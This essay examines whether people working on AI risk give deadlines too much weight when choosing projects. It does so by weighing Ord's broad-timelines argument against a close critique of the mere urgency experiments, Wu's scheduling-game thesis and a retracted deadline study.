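# Overweighting urgency as a bias in AI risk prioritisation

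## What it means to give urgency too much weight

Overweighting urgency means choosing a task because the time for it is running out, when another task would have been more valuable. Consumer researchers have reported this tendency in experiments with small tasks and small payments. A similar error could distort how people choose work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where many expect the decisive years to come soon. But they may also be right to hurry. To distinguish bias from justified hurry, we need a standard for how much weight a deadline deserves, and we first need to separate the different things people mean by "urgent".

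Work on AI risk tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Technical researchers look for ways to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend, a problem known as alignment. Political work aims at regulation, treaties between states or safety rules inside AI companies. Most of this work has to produce results before AI becomes powerful enough to change civilisation, and nobody knows when that will be. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, compares two forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median year for the full automation of remote work. Part of the gap arises because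 they were forecasting different thresholds, and the rest comes from thin evidence. AI systems improve quickly on the tests they are given, but as Ord points out in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), nobody knows how many further tests remain.

The dispute affects what people choose to do. Someone who expects two more years will want to work on the safety rules of the companies now in the lead, while someone who expects fifteen could train students who will run those companies' safety teams or the ministries that regulate them.

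### The terms

A person's AI timelines are their probabilities for when AI will reach a stated threshold. Ord's threshold is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. He chose it as a deadline for planning because projects that mature afterwards are likely to face severe disruption. He also argues for broad timelines, which spread the probability over a wide range of years.

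An action's importance is the value it yields if done in time, and its urgency is the value lost by delaying it. *TBM 374*, a post in cutlefish's business strategy newsletter, defines urgency in nearly the same way and contrasts two companies. The first is competing in a market where whichever firm reaches a 30 per cent share first pulls ahead, so it loses something with every month it waits. The second wants to sell extra products to its existing customers. It also has a deadline, this year's renewal season, but it loses little by missing it because it will probably get another good chance next year.

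Many psychologists use "urgency" differently. *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024), a thesis on how people manage task lists, treats urgency as the closeness of a deadline. This report instead uses "completion window" for the period in which someone can still do a task. A short completion window often goes with high urgency, but not always. For example, a discount that ends tonight and returns tomorrow has a window of a few hours, but waiting costs nothing.

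A project's payoff lag is the time between starting the work and it having most of its effect. Slow work is work with a payoff lag of about five years or more. Ord's examples include founding a research field, building an organisation or a movement, writing a book, and advancing within a government department.

Slow work often can't wait, though it can seem to because it seldom has a deadline. Suppose transformative AI were to arrive at the start of 2034. A project with a payoff lag of seven years would have a shorter window for starting than a six-month project. It would have to begin by the start of 2027 to have most of its effect beforehand, while the six-month project could begin as late as the middle of 2033.

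### Warranted, felt and spurious urgency

Urgency is warranted when delay would destroy value. Felt urgency is a state of mind that may not match the facts. Porter (2024), in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, compares it to a sense of injustice, which can also be more or less accurate. His example is a student whose test has been postponed. The reasons to study have become less urgent, but the student still feels the pressure until they learn of the postponement.

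Spurious urgency is a short completion window that gives no reason to prefer the task. Meng Zhu, who led the experiments on the subject, described it to Medical Xpress (2018) as "an illusion of expiration". Porter argues that the reason to take an opportunity has to come from what it is worth, and that its narrowing is not in itself a reason. A nurse giving CPR has the same reason throughout, which is that the patient's brain needs oxygen. That reason grows more urgent with each minute without blood flow, but only because the brain matters in the first place.

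Porter even says that nothing is both urgent and unimportant, and that tasks described this way only feel urgent. Writers on time management, who tell readers to drop urgent but unimportant tasks, would disagree with this wording, but Porter thinks the dispute is mostly about terminology.

People can feel too much urgency or too little. They may rush to meet a deadline that does not matter, or feel no pressure about a danger that is close. Critics make both complaints about AI, so evidence that some people feel rushed does little to show whether people give urgency too much weight.

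Porter holds that urgent considerations close deliberation, so that past a certain point, a person who keeps weighing the options is failing to respond properly. He imagines a doctor whose patient is losing nerve function day by day. A test would take a day to confirm the diagnosis, and the drug needs four to ten days to work. The patient loses nerve tissue while the doctor waits for more certainty, so at some point the doctor has to commit. If Porter is right, warranted urgency sometimes excuses people from careful comparison. A mistaken sense of urgency would then be especially harmful, because it would cut off the comparison that might have exposed the mistake.

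### Ordering tasks and choosing between them

Suppose a task worth 3 expires on Friday and a task worth 5 never expires. Each will take all the time left before Friday.

If the worker will have time for the larger task next week, the smaller task, which is about to expire, should go first. Doing the smaller task now and the larger one next week yields 3 + 5 = 8. Doing the larger one now yields only 5, because the smaller one will have expired by the time the worker is free. Doing the less important task first is therefore not a sign of bias in this case.

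If there is time for only one of two tasks, the deadline is irrelevant to the choice. If one task yields 5 units of value and the other yields 3, a person who picks the second because it expires on Friday loses 2 units.

When one worker has time to finish every task on a list by its deadline, doing the tasks in order of deadline will get them all done on time. Suppose a schedule meets every deadline but places one task directly before another that is due earlier. The two can be swapped without making either late. The task due earlier now finishes sooner, and the other finishes when the pair used to finish, which was before the earlier deadline and so before its own. Repeating such swaps puts the whole list in deadline order with no task late. This argument assumes there is time for everything. When there isn't, following deadline order can mean leaving out the most valuable task.

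Real cases tend to fall in between, because the worker does not know whether there will be a next week. Let *p* be the chance that the larger task can still be completed if it waits. Taking the expiring task first is worth 3 + 5*p*, and taking the larger task first is worth 5, so taking the expiring task first is better whenever *p* is above 0.4. Two people who agree about both payoffs can still disagree about which task to take first if their estimates of *p* differ.

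Someone who does an urgent task first isn't necessarily giving urgency too much weight. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018) lists several good reasons for doing so: the important task may be harder and further from completion, the urgent one may bring a reward sooner and with more certainty, or the person may intend to do both. The paper defines the mere urgency effect as the preference for urgent tasks that remains once an experimenter has controlled for these reasons.

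Researchers who plan to do urgent work first can end up neglecting other work without ever deciding to. A researcher might put off foundational work for a month to answer a government consultation, then find another consultation to answer every month for six years. People in AI safety sometimes argue that short-timelines work should come first because there will be time for the rest if timelines turn out to be long. This is an argument about which work to do first, and it holds only if the rest can still succeed after a late start and somebody does eventually do it.

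### Too much compared with what?

"Overweighting" is a comparative term. To show that someone gives urgency too much weight, a critic has to say how much would have been right.

A laboratory experiment can measure whether people give urgency too much weight. Wu had people play a game in which each round offered six tasks, each with a point value and a deadline, and 30 turns to do them. In the first experiment every task took five turns, and the deadlines were too tight for any player to finish all six. A computer found the best order by trying every possibility. Wu could then compare each player's order with the best one and with two crude strategies, always taking the nearest deadline and always taking the most points. This comparison can show too little attention to deadlines as easily as too much.

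Nobody can enumerate the possible futures of AI in this way, so the benchmark has to come from estimates of how likely transformative AI is by each date, how long each project takes to produce results, and how much it would achieve if those results came in time. Strong concern about deadlines is therefore not in itself evidence of bias. One commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within five years at 50 per cent. For someone with that belief, a heavy emphasis on near-term work may be justified. If the belief is wrong, the fault is in the forecast, and better forecasting would correct it. Overweighting urgency is a different fault, which would persist even in someone whose probabilities were perfect.

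A benchmark that gave deadlines no weight would not be neutral either, because it would count every sensible response to a real deadline as bias. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, usually compares causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. In a forum thread titled *Urgency in the ITN framework*, one participant noted that this framework omits urgency, and asked whether, if two threats could each cause human extinction and one is likely to strike sooner, that one should get more resources, all else being equal. The thread also includes the suggestion that a suitable version of neglectedness could capture what matters about urgency, but the question is fair either way.

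### The charge in four premises

The claim that urgency distorts work on AI risk runs together several claims, and it is easier to assess with the parts separated:

1. People give short completion windows more weight than the payoffs warrant.
2. People who discuss AI safety constantly supply one another with cues that a window is closing.
3. These cues move effort towards near-term work further than the probabilities and payoffs justify.
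4. The work that lost this effort was worth more than the work that gained it.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. People may show the psychological tendency when choosing between two brief paid tasks but not when choosing a research agenda. Wu's players, who had whole lists of tasks to manage, made the opposite mistake when they could not plan ahead, pursuing points and missing deadlines.

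Ord sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. But a forecast that AI will arrive by 2028 becomes a cue that a task is urgent only when a reader connects it with a particular window for action, such as the months before a legislature votes. Some of those windows will be real, and in those cases the cue correctly informs the reader that time is limited.

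A bias towards urgency can improve how a community divides its effort if the community started out giving too little to the possibility of early AI. Suppose it gave that possibility a tenth of its effort when a third was justified by the probabilities. If an exaggerated sense of urgency raised the share to a quarter, the community would be closer to the right allocation.

Finally, a shift towards near-term projects may sacrifice less than the number of abandoned slow projects suggests. The reader who put 50 per cent on five-year timelines also thought that work focused on short timelines generally remains useful if timelines turn out long, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if they turn out short.

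The charge needs all four premises, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. A person who gave the first a 70 per cent chance, and each later one 70 per cent on the assumption that those before it were true, would give the whole argument about a 24 per cent chance. Effort could still be badly placed if the psychological premise were false, because of overconfident forecasts or fear of regret, which Ord discusses in the interview with Wiblin. People imagine spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, and they avoid the project so as not to feel like a "chump", although it may have been the right decision given the odds.

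### Ord's two-sided claim

Ord thinks the world at large hedges too little against transformative AI arriving early. He also thinks the people already working to make its arrival go well may be underrating slow work.

Ord holds the first view more firmly. In the interview, recorded in July 2026, he called governments' neglect of early AI "the bigger mistake". He is more tentative about his colleagues. In his March 2026 essay, he granted that it is hard to know the full portfolio of work, and said only that there was a risk that the specialists had gone past hedging into betting. He uses "hedging" to mean giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then, and "betting" to mean acting as though early arrival were settled.

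He explains the difference with the example of a town beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, others in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take longer than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But if it only draws up the plan and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. The town can't excuse this by citing whichever expert it finds most convenient.

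Ord's worry about his colleagues depends only on wide uncertainty about dates and some slow projects with large payoffs. It does not depend on the mere urgency effect or any other quirk of psychology, though a bias towards short windows might be one reason people pass those projects over.

Some of Ord's readers reject this description. One commented on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* that the specialists are hedging poorly against early AI, because they put too much effort into trying to solve alignment and too little into gaining more time, and because much of their research on other problems rests on the unstated assumption that AI will arrive late. On this view, even the people most worried about AI give its early arrival too little weight. Neither Ord nor the commenter gives figures for how many people are working on each problem.

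## What the mere urgency experiments found

The first premise of the charge is that people give short completion windows more weight than the payoffs warrant. Its main support is five experiments that Zhu, Yang and Hsee ran and published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2018. Their abstract states the conclusion but gives no percentages. The figures below come from journalists, a columnist and a marketing newsletter, who cover some of the experiments in much more detail than others.

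Zhu has told reporters that she came to the subject after several friends learned they had late-stage cancer, which earlier check-ups might have caught. She noticed that she kept postponing her own annual check-up, which had no deadline, to work on presentations and papers due the next day. Because a check-up and a paper differ in many ways, she needed two tasks that differed in almost nothing but their deadlines to find out whether the deadline itself was responsible.

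### Chocolates and letter strings

The Press Herald described a laboratory experiment in which 124 people chose between two jobs writing product reviews, one for three Hershey's Kisses and the other for five. The researchers told one group that the reward was the only difference between the jobs, and almost everyone in it chose the five chocolates. They told another group that it had ten minutes to complete one job and 24 hours for the other. A computer program appeared to assign the rewards at random, but the researchers had rigged it so that the ten-minute job always earned three chocolates. In this group, 31 per cent chose the ten-minute job.

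"Almost everyone" is too vague to show the size of the effect. Why We Buy's *Mere Urgency Effect*, an issue of a marketing newsletter, gives the share who took three chocolates as 13.3 per cent without deadlines and 31.3 per cent with them. A newsletter is weak evidence for a number, but these numbers fit the newspaper's account well. If 124 is the total for both groups, the only split that produces both percentages is 8 out of 60 people taking the smaller reward without deadlines and 20 out of 64 with them. That is a gap of 18 percentage points, and the data are reasonably compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 4 to about 32 points. So the deadlines probably did influence people, but we can't tell from this experiment alone whether the influence was slight or large.

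Chocolate is an awkward reward for this purpose because some people would rather have three chocolates than five. Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, and the researchers paid cash in follow-up experiments. Williams, in *Why we prioritise urgency over importance*, a column on productivity, describes a job typing strings of letters backwards, so that "rlgows" became "swoglr". Participants could reverse six strings for 12 cents or for 16 cents. One condition had a five-minute deadline and the other a 50-minute deadline. In one test, 35.3 per cent of people in the five-minute condition took the lower payment, against 13.9 per cent in the 50-minute condition. In another test, apparently with the same payments, the shares were 48.1 and 7.3 per cent.

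Williams does not make clear which job the five-minute deadline applied to. It presumably applied only to the 12-cent job, because the column quotes a sentence from the paper that contrasts low-paying urgent tasks with tasks that have "higher payoffs yet longer completion windows". If the deadline had applied to both jobs, participants would have had no reason to think of the 12-cent job as the urgent one.

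| Payoffs | Windows | Took the lower payoff when it was urgent | Took the lower payoff in the comparison group | Gap | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 chocolates | 10 minutes or 24 hours | 31.3% | 13.3% | 18 points | Why We Buy |
| 12 or 16 cents | 5 or 50 minutes | 35.3% | 13.9% | 21 points | Williams |
| 12 or 16 cents | 5 or 50 minutes | 48.1% | 7.3% | 41 points | Williams |

The researchers also used larger rewards. According to Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018), some participants chose an urgent task that paid a $20 Amazon gift card over a less urgent one that paid $25. The article does not give the share who did so. It describes the participants across the studies as college students and paid online workers.

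### How many people the deadline moved

Most participants chose the better-paid task even when the other task was about to expire. About 69% of those who faced the short window chose the five chocolates. In the letter-string tests, about 65% and 52% chose the higher payment.

Popular accounts often get this wrong. ATD, an association for people who train employees, wrote in 2018 that "most people" opt for the urgent but less important work. Government Executive wrote that "more people" chose the worse-paid chore, which is true if it means more than in the comparison group but not if it means most people, since none of the three reported shares was a majority.

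The raw shares also overstate the deadline's effect, because some people take the worse-paid task even when it isn't urgent. They may have misread the instructions or may not care about four cents. Without a comparison group, a critic could attribute the whole 31 per cent in the chocolate experiment to carelessness or dieting.

Subtracting the comparison group leaves a net shift of 18, 21 and 41 people in every hundred. At least that many chose the urgent option because of the deadline. Each person chose under only one condition, so we can't tell who would have chosen differently under the other. In the chocolate experiment, 31 in every hundred people took three chocolates under the deadline. The deadline caused 18 of those choices if everyone who would have taken three anyway still did, and all 31 if none of them did.

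The gap in one letter-string test was about twice the gap in the other, which may reflect a difference in procedure or chance. Williams gives no sample sizes, but if each group had about 50 people, the margin of error on each gap would be around 16 points either way, and the true effect could easily be the same size in both tests.

The shares are also a poor measure of how strongly the deadline influenced people's choices. The worse-paid task paid 40 per cent less in chocolates, 25 per cent less in cents and 20 per cent less in gift cards, but the first two losses are trivial in absolute terms. Someone who doesn't care about four cents needs only a slight nudge to give them up. To measure the deadline's influence, an experimenter would have to keep raising the difference in pay until people stopped choosing the worse-paid task. The gift-card choice suggests that for some people a deadline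 can outweigh five dollars, but without a share for that choice, we can't tell how many.

### Removing the sensible reasons

The researchers tried to design tasks to which none of the good reasons for doing urgent work first would apply.

The urgent task was no easier than the other, because the work was the same for both rewards. Government Executive reported that the job descriptions made clear the work would take only three minutes, which left seven minutes to spare in the ten-minute window. Participants therefore had little reason to fear running out of time, and they weren't getting the thrill of racing the clock.

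A participant might still have wondered why anyone would allow 24 hours for a three-minute job, and concluded that it must be harder than it looked. In a separate paper, described in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018), Zhu and other co-authors found that people do make this kind of inference. Distant deadlines made tasks such as planning for retirement or organising a party seem more difficult, even though the deadlines had nothing to do with how difficult the tasks were. The mistake was smaller when the task had a clear procedure and a clear solution. Reversing a string of letters has both, so this inference probably explains little of the letter-string result. It could explain more of the product-review result, because that task is less well defined.

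Participants also couldn't do the urgent task first and the better-paid one afterwards. Zhu told Government Executive that people could do the short tasks only once, and that completing one did not give them access to another paid task. Starting with an expiring task makes sense only if there is some chance of completing the other one later, so the choice should have depended on the payoffs alone.

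According to Zhu's abstract, the experiments also controlled for the appeal of a sooner or more certain reward. A person with 24 hours to do a three-minute job can still do it immediately, so neither reward has to come later than the other. But this depends on when the researchers handed over the rewards, which the press accounts do not mention. If participants expected to come back the next day for their five chocolates, they had a sensible reason to take three now.

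Participants in these experiments also knew what each job involved and what it paid, and Zhu said the researchers "left no room" for them to infer that a job was attractive because it was available for only ten minutes. People tend to assume that scarce things are valuable. A shopper who reads that only four pairs of shoes are left, for example, may conclude that the shoes are well made or good value. The payments also appeared to be random, and participants who believed that chance had set them had no reason to suspect that the better-paid job paid more because it was more unpleasant.

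### Why the researchers call it a violation of dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. The principle of dominance is that nobody should choose a dominated option. Zhu, Yang and Hsee argue in their abstract that the mere urgency effect violates this principle, because people choose "objectively worse options over objectively better options".

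In the letter-string task, both jobs required the same work, but the urgent one paid four cents less and had a five-minute window instead of a 50-minute one. The longer window was, if anything, an advantage, because participants could still finish within the first five minutes or take a break before starting.

Most choices about time involve a trade-off. If someone can have $20 today or $25 next year, one option is sooner and the other is larger, so people can reasonably disagree about which is better. To call taking the $20 a mistake, a critic would need to know how patient that person ought to be and how badly they needed the money. The critic doesn't need to know this when one option dominates the other, because every way of trading money against time gives the same answer. Zhu and her co-authors could therefore identify an error without first deciding how much weight a deadline deserves,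 whereas Wu needed a computer to find the best order of tasks before she could say whether her players had gone wrong.

Their argument assumes that the urgent task had no other benefit. According to Government Executive, participants who felt busy tended to choose the urgent task just to "get it out of the way". Someone who starts at once can finish either task in three minutes, but people who know that they procrastinate might expect to put off the better-paid one and then forget about it.

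For these people, the shorter deadline could justify accepting less money. Suppose they are sure to do the urgent job for 12 cents, but have only a 70 per cent chance of ever doing the other job for 16 cents. The other job is then worth only 11.2 cents on average. The urgent job is the better choice for anyone who puts their chance of finishing the other one below 75 per cent. The equivalent threshold is 60 per cent for the chocolates and 80 per cent for the gift cards.

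This objection fails if participants had to start work immediately after choosing, because they then had no opportunity to procrastinate. Even if they could wait, many would have had to be very pessimistic about their own procrastination to justify giving up two chocolates out of five. Expecting to procrastinate might explain some of the choices, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

### Attention to time and away from payoffs

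Zhu and her co-authors think the effect occurs because noticing a short window makes people think more about time and less about what each task pays, so the difference in pay has less influence on their choice. Ashwani Monga, a consumer researcher at Rutgers University who was not involved in the work, told the Press Herald that a shorter time span can shift attention from the payoff "to time itself".

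Forgetting the pay would not by itself make anyone favour the urgent task. People who had forgotten which job paid 16 cents would have no reason to prefer either one, so a large group of them would split about evenly. The 48 per cent in one of the letter-string tests is close to an even split, but forgetting alone would produce that figure only if nearly everyone had forgotten, which is hard to believe when the choice is between two short jobs. More plausibly, a smaller number of people lost track of the pay and then fell back on a habit of dealing first with whatever expires first.

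Some of the evidence comes from participants' accounts of their own thinking. Williams reports that people in the urgent condition were more likely to mention the deadline than the outcome. This fits the explanation but isn't a strong test of it, because these people had just read about a deadline and would have been thinking about it whether or not it affected their choice. If they described their thoughts after choosing, those who had picked the urgent task may also have mentioned the deadline to justify their decision.

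If the mere urgency effect depends on attention to time, it should be stronger in people who think about time a lot. Ercolano reports that it was more pronounced in people who considered themselves generally busy. Zhu's interpretation, as she told the Press Herald, is that constant busyness makes people "chronically sensitive to time pressure".

The newspaper attributes this finding to surveys, which suggests that the researchers asked people how busy they felt instead of making some of them busy. People who feel busy may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with attention to time. For example, they may read instructions more hastily and miss that the other task pays more. They may also have learned that they never get round to anything without a deadline. Doing the expiring task first could then be a good rule in their ordinary lives, and they may have followed it out of habit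 in the experiment, where it no longer made sense.

In the most direct test, the researchers reminded participants of the payoffs at the moment of choice. If people take the urgent task because they like completing urgent tasks, the reminder should make little difference, since they already know what each task pays. If they take it because they have stopped thinking about the pay, the reminder should change some of their choices.

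The reminder reduced the effect, though accounts differ on how much. Ercolano, in an article Johns Hopkins University issued to publicise the research, wrote that the reminder "diminished" it. Williams wrote that a reminder could "nullify" it, which would mean that people no longer preferred the urgent task once they had the payoffs in mind. Neither gives the share of people who chose each task. Unless the groups were large, it would be hard to distinguish a small remaining effect from none, so Ercolano's wording is safer. Part of the reduction may have come from people trying to please the experimenter, since reminding them of the payoffs also hints that the payoffs should decide their choice.

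This experiment helps show whether people were making a mistake by their own standards. According to Zhu's abstract, people "behave as if" an urgent task had an appeal of its own, which leaves open whether it does. If participants did enjoy completing urgent tasks, those who gave up four cents got something in return. But the reminder gave participants no new information, so anyone who would choose the urgent task without it and the better-paid task with it probably cares more about the money than the deadline, and would have lost four cents for nothing without the reminder.

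## How far the laboratory findings reach

If a reminder of the payoffs weakens the pull of a short deadline, seeing the payoffs the whole time should weaken it further. The players in Wu's scheduling game could see every task's point value and deadline, and they made the opposite mistake to Zhu's participants, chasing points and letting deadlines pass. This is the best evidence against the claim that people generally give short windows too much weight, but it comes from a master's thesis that the university's repository lists as unreviewed, and no journal appears to have published the experiments since.

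### Chasing points and missing deadlines

For her first experiment, Wu recruited 320 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs. She paid them $2 each, plus a bonus of up to $1 based on their score in one of the nine rounds, chosen at random. The deadlines usually left time for four of the six tasks in a round. A player who started with a 300-point task due on the last turn could miss a 150-point task due on turn 5, even though there was time for both.

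Wu randomly assigned the players to two groups. Planners arranged the whole list and could rearrange it before submitting, while selectors picked one task at a time and couldn't go back. She then dropped 81 people who had scored below chance in at least seven rounds, most of whom had completed very few tasks. The table gives the median for each group. Resemblance is a correlation between two orderings, so a score of 1 means they are identical.

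| | Planners | Selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible points earned | 90% | 81% |
| Resemblance to the best order | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Resemblance to the order of deadlines | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Resemblance to the order of point values | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Weight on points minus weight on deadlines | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Both groups gave points more weight than deadlines, which isn't a mistake in itself, since Wu was paying them for points. The evidence of a mistake comes from the crude strategies she simulated. Always taking the nearest deadline earned 85 per cent of the possible points on average, and always taking the most valuable task earned 82 per cent. The typical selector earned 81 per cent and would probably have done better by ignoring the point values and always taking the nearest deadline.

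The evidence for a difference between planners and selectors is weaker than the evidence that selectors make the mistake. Wu excluded 57 planners but only 24 selectors, possibly because the planning screen rejected impossible schedules and frustrated players responded by dismissing tasks. If these exclusions removed more of the worst performers from the planning group, they would make planners look better.

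Wu's results don't support the claim in her abstract that players favoured importance more heavily as it came into greater conflict with urgency. In some rounds the most valuable tasks were also due soonest, and in others they tended to be due last. In the first experiment, players' weight on points was highest when value and urgency agreed and lowest when they conflicted. The high figure may mean little, because it is hard to tell which feature a player is following when the most valuable task is also the most urgent, but nothing suggests that the preference for points grew with the conflict. The preference did more harm, though, when the most valuable tasks were no longer the most urgent. Selectors then earned about 4 percentage points less, while planners did about equally well throughout.

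The second experiment had 603 new players, 483 of whom remained after exclusions, and they picked tasks as they went. Some had tasks that all took five turns, and others had tasks that took two to eight. The players' choices bore almost no relation to the order of deadlines: the average resemblance was 0.09 when all tasks were the same length and −0.01 when lengths varied. Wu had expected varied lengths to draw people towards short tasks, but players kept going for large point totals and paid too little attention to how many turns each task took. Someone who chose work on AI risk this way would give too much priority to big, slow projects.

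Wu also let some of these players leave a task half-finished and start another. Switching never helped in this game, and players who switched more often tended to earn fewer points. Those who could switch averaged 72 per cent of the possible points, compared with 80 per cent for those who had to finish each task they started.

Wu gave her players a questionnaire on how they make decisions, and in both experiments those who described themselves as more intuitive followed the order of deadlines less. The correlations were modest, at −0.23 and −0.15. Intuitive players also strayed further from the best order, so they may have been less systematic. Even so, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if people were intuitively drawn to short deadlines and needed careful thought to resist them.

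### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

Wu suggests that the payoffs in the 2018 experiments were too similar to hold people's attention. Participants there chose between 12 and 16 cents, while her tasks ranged from about 50 to 450 points. In money, however, the widest gap her players were likely to see was worth about 4 cents on average, the same as in the letter-string task. A gap of 400 points in a round with 1,000 points available was worth 40 cents, and the round had only a one-in-nine chance of counting towards the bonus. If the size of the payoffs explains why the results differed, the cause must be the ratio between them or how large the numbers look on the screen.

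Wu's second suggestion is that a long list makes each task feel less urgent. Zhu's participants had only one expiring job, whereas Wu's players had six deadlines in each round and knew they couldn't meet them all, so no single deadline stood out. Wu's players also did no work, since they "completed" a task by placing it in the order. Wu thinks this may have made the deadlines feel remote.

She also points to the instructions, which told players to earn as many points as possible. After each round, the game displayed their score beside the best possible score. This in effect reminded all her players of the payoffs, whereas Zhu's team reminded only some participants. People in both sets of experiments may have overweighted whatever was most prominent, whether deadlines or payoffs, and neglected the other.

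The two results may differ less because of attention than because of what counted as the right answer. In the letter-string task, the correct weight for the deadline was zero, so any error in weighting it had to be overweighting. In Wu's game, players lost points for missing a deadline, and the best order tended to resemble the order of deadlines, which she lists as a limitation. Someone who gave deadlines the same moderate weight in every situation would therefore appear to overweight urgency in the first setting and underweight it in the second.

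Wu calls for experiments that test each difference between her method and Zhu's separately. Without them, the evidence supports only the claim that some people will give up a little money for a deadline that doesn't matter, at least when they face a single choice and nothing draws their attention to the payoffs. The charge of bias requires that people also give too much weight to deadlines that do matter, which doesn't follow from this evidence.

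### Early starts and distant deadlines

Precrastination, the habit of starting or finishing a task sooner than is useful, is easy to confuse with the mere urgency effect. *Workplace precrastination* (Guo, Cho and Nifadkar, 2025) quotes the usual definition, "hastening of subgoal completion, even at the expense of extra physical effort", before offering its own. In laboratory versions, people carry buckets or move objects. In one study it describes, participants finished memory tasks more quickly but less accurately. In another, 22 per cent of participants consistently chose the hasty option across repeated trials. The common explanation is that an unfinished task burdens the mind, and people will accept some disadvantage to be rid of it.

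Guo and colleagues group the mere urgency effect with precrastination, and the two overlap somewhat. The participants who told Zhu's team they took the urgent job to get it out of the way could have been precrastinating. But precrastination doesn't require a short window or a choice between payoffs, since a person can precrastinate with a single task and a month to do it.

The tendency could help or harm slow work. Guo and colleagues divide it into an immediate start, rapid progress and early completion. An eagerness to start would help someone founding a research field, because the work has to begin years before anyone needs its results. A wish to be finished would do harm, because it could lead people to declare the field founded after one conference and a reading list, or to avoid the project because it would take a decade to finish.

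The other tendency is the mere deadline effect, in which people infer from a distant deadline that a task is difficult. This inference might have put some participants off the 24-hour review job. In *Mere Deadline Effect*, Zhu, Bagchi and Hock (2019) also found that people who thought the goal was harder set aside more time and money for it. That helps when people would otherwise commit too little, as with retirement savings. But thinking a goal is harder can also lead them to commit more than they can spare, to procrastinate, or to quit.

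A funder subject to this effect might judge a ten-year training programme harder than it is, and either give it a larger budget or turn it down. The effect doesn't predict which, but it suggests that some people may avoid slow work because it looks daunting, which a critic could easily mistake for a preference for urgency. The deadlines in the experiments were arbitrary, though, whereas a ten-year schedule for founding a field usually indicates that the job really is difficult.

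If a distant deadline makes a goal seem harder, a closer one should make it seem easier. Oddly, someone who moved their date for transformative AI from 2040 to 2030 might then think alignment was a smaller problem than they had before. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### The missing replications

No direct replication of the mere urgency effect appears to have been published. Wu writes that the effect "did not replicate" in her game, but her game differed too much from the original experiments to count as an attempt at direct replication. The evidence for the effect therefore comes from five experiments by one team, which is better than a single study but leaves open whether another team would get the same result.

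A better-known experiment on deadlines, reported by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in 2002, shows why this matters. Sixty people had three weeks to proofread three documents. Those with a separate deadline each week found an average of 136 errors, and those with a single deadline at the end found 71. The paper gathered more than 2,100 citations, and Wu's thesis cites it as evidence that people manage their tasks badly.

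More than twenty years later, Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the experiment with 124 people, having registered their methods and hypotheses before collecting data. The type of deadline made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or payment. They had run an almost identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier and got virtually the same results. They had to reconstruct the materials because the original researchers no longer had the instructions, and many of their participants dropped out, whereas the original paper mentioned no dropouts. These differences might explain a weaker effect, but they don't easily explain why such a large one disappeared.

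The original data had more serious problems. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, published on Data Colada, their blog investigating suspect research, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined a file that Hyndman had received from Ariely's email account in 2006. They report that 18 of the 20 people with the single final deadline had found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three documents as someone else in the group. They concluded that the file contained severely altered or fabricated data. Wertenbroch, who said he had never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not settle the questions about them from his records or memory. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*,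 2026).

A different team ran the mere urgency experiments, on a different question, so none of this is evidence that anything was wrong with them. The effects also differ in size. The gap between 136 and 71 errors was 2.5 standard deviations, which Simonsohn and colleagues point out is larger than the average difference in height between men and women. By a standard conversion, the three gaps that journalists reported from the mere urgency experiments were about 0.6 to 1.4 standard deviations, which is large for psychology but believable.

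A finding about deadlines can enter textbooks and time-management advice without anyone closely replicating the experiment. Results on deadlines also seem to depend heavily on the details of the task. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger and colleagues that offered people $95 for studying 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 per cent of participants without weekly deadlines succeeded, compared with about 40 per cent of those with them.

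### From cents and minutes to grants and careers

Even if other teams confirmed the mere urgency effect, findings from a three-minute typing job might not apply to the choice between a policy post and a decade of research. No known window in the 2018 experiments lasted longer than a day, whereas the "short" window in AI safety may be two years. If the effect depends on the relative length of the two windows, two years against ten could work much like five minutes against 50. But if it depends on a feeling that time is about to run out, a deadline two years away may not produce that feeling.

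People also take longer over these decisions. Someone choosing a career in AI safety may spend months on it and ask several people for advice, thinking repeatedly about what each option could achieve. If the effect comes from forgetting the payoffs, that deliberation should weaken it, as the reminder did in the experiment.

But the reminder worked by giving participants amounts they could compare, 12 cents and 16 cents. Nobody knows what a new research field would be worth, even to within a factor of ten, while the date of a legislative vote may be printed on a calendar. If people overweight whatever is most prominent, they could give deadlines more weight in AI safety than Wu's players did, because the point values in her game were as plain as the deadlines. This is speculation, but an experimenter could test it cheaply by replacing the point values in Wu's game with wide ranges and seeing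 whether players begin to follow the deadlines.

Uncertain payoffs also make it harder to call such behaviour a bias. If a grantmaker can't tell which of two projects is worth more and may have time for both, it makes sense to start with the one that expires first, even though the same choice was an error in the laboratory.

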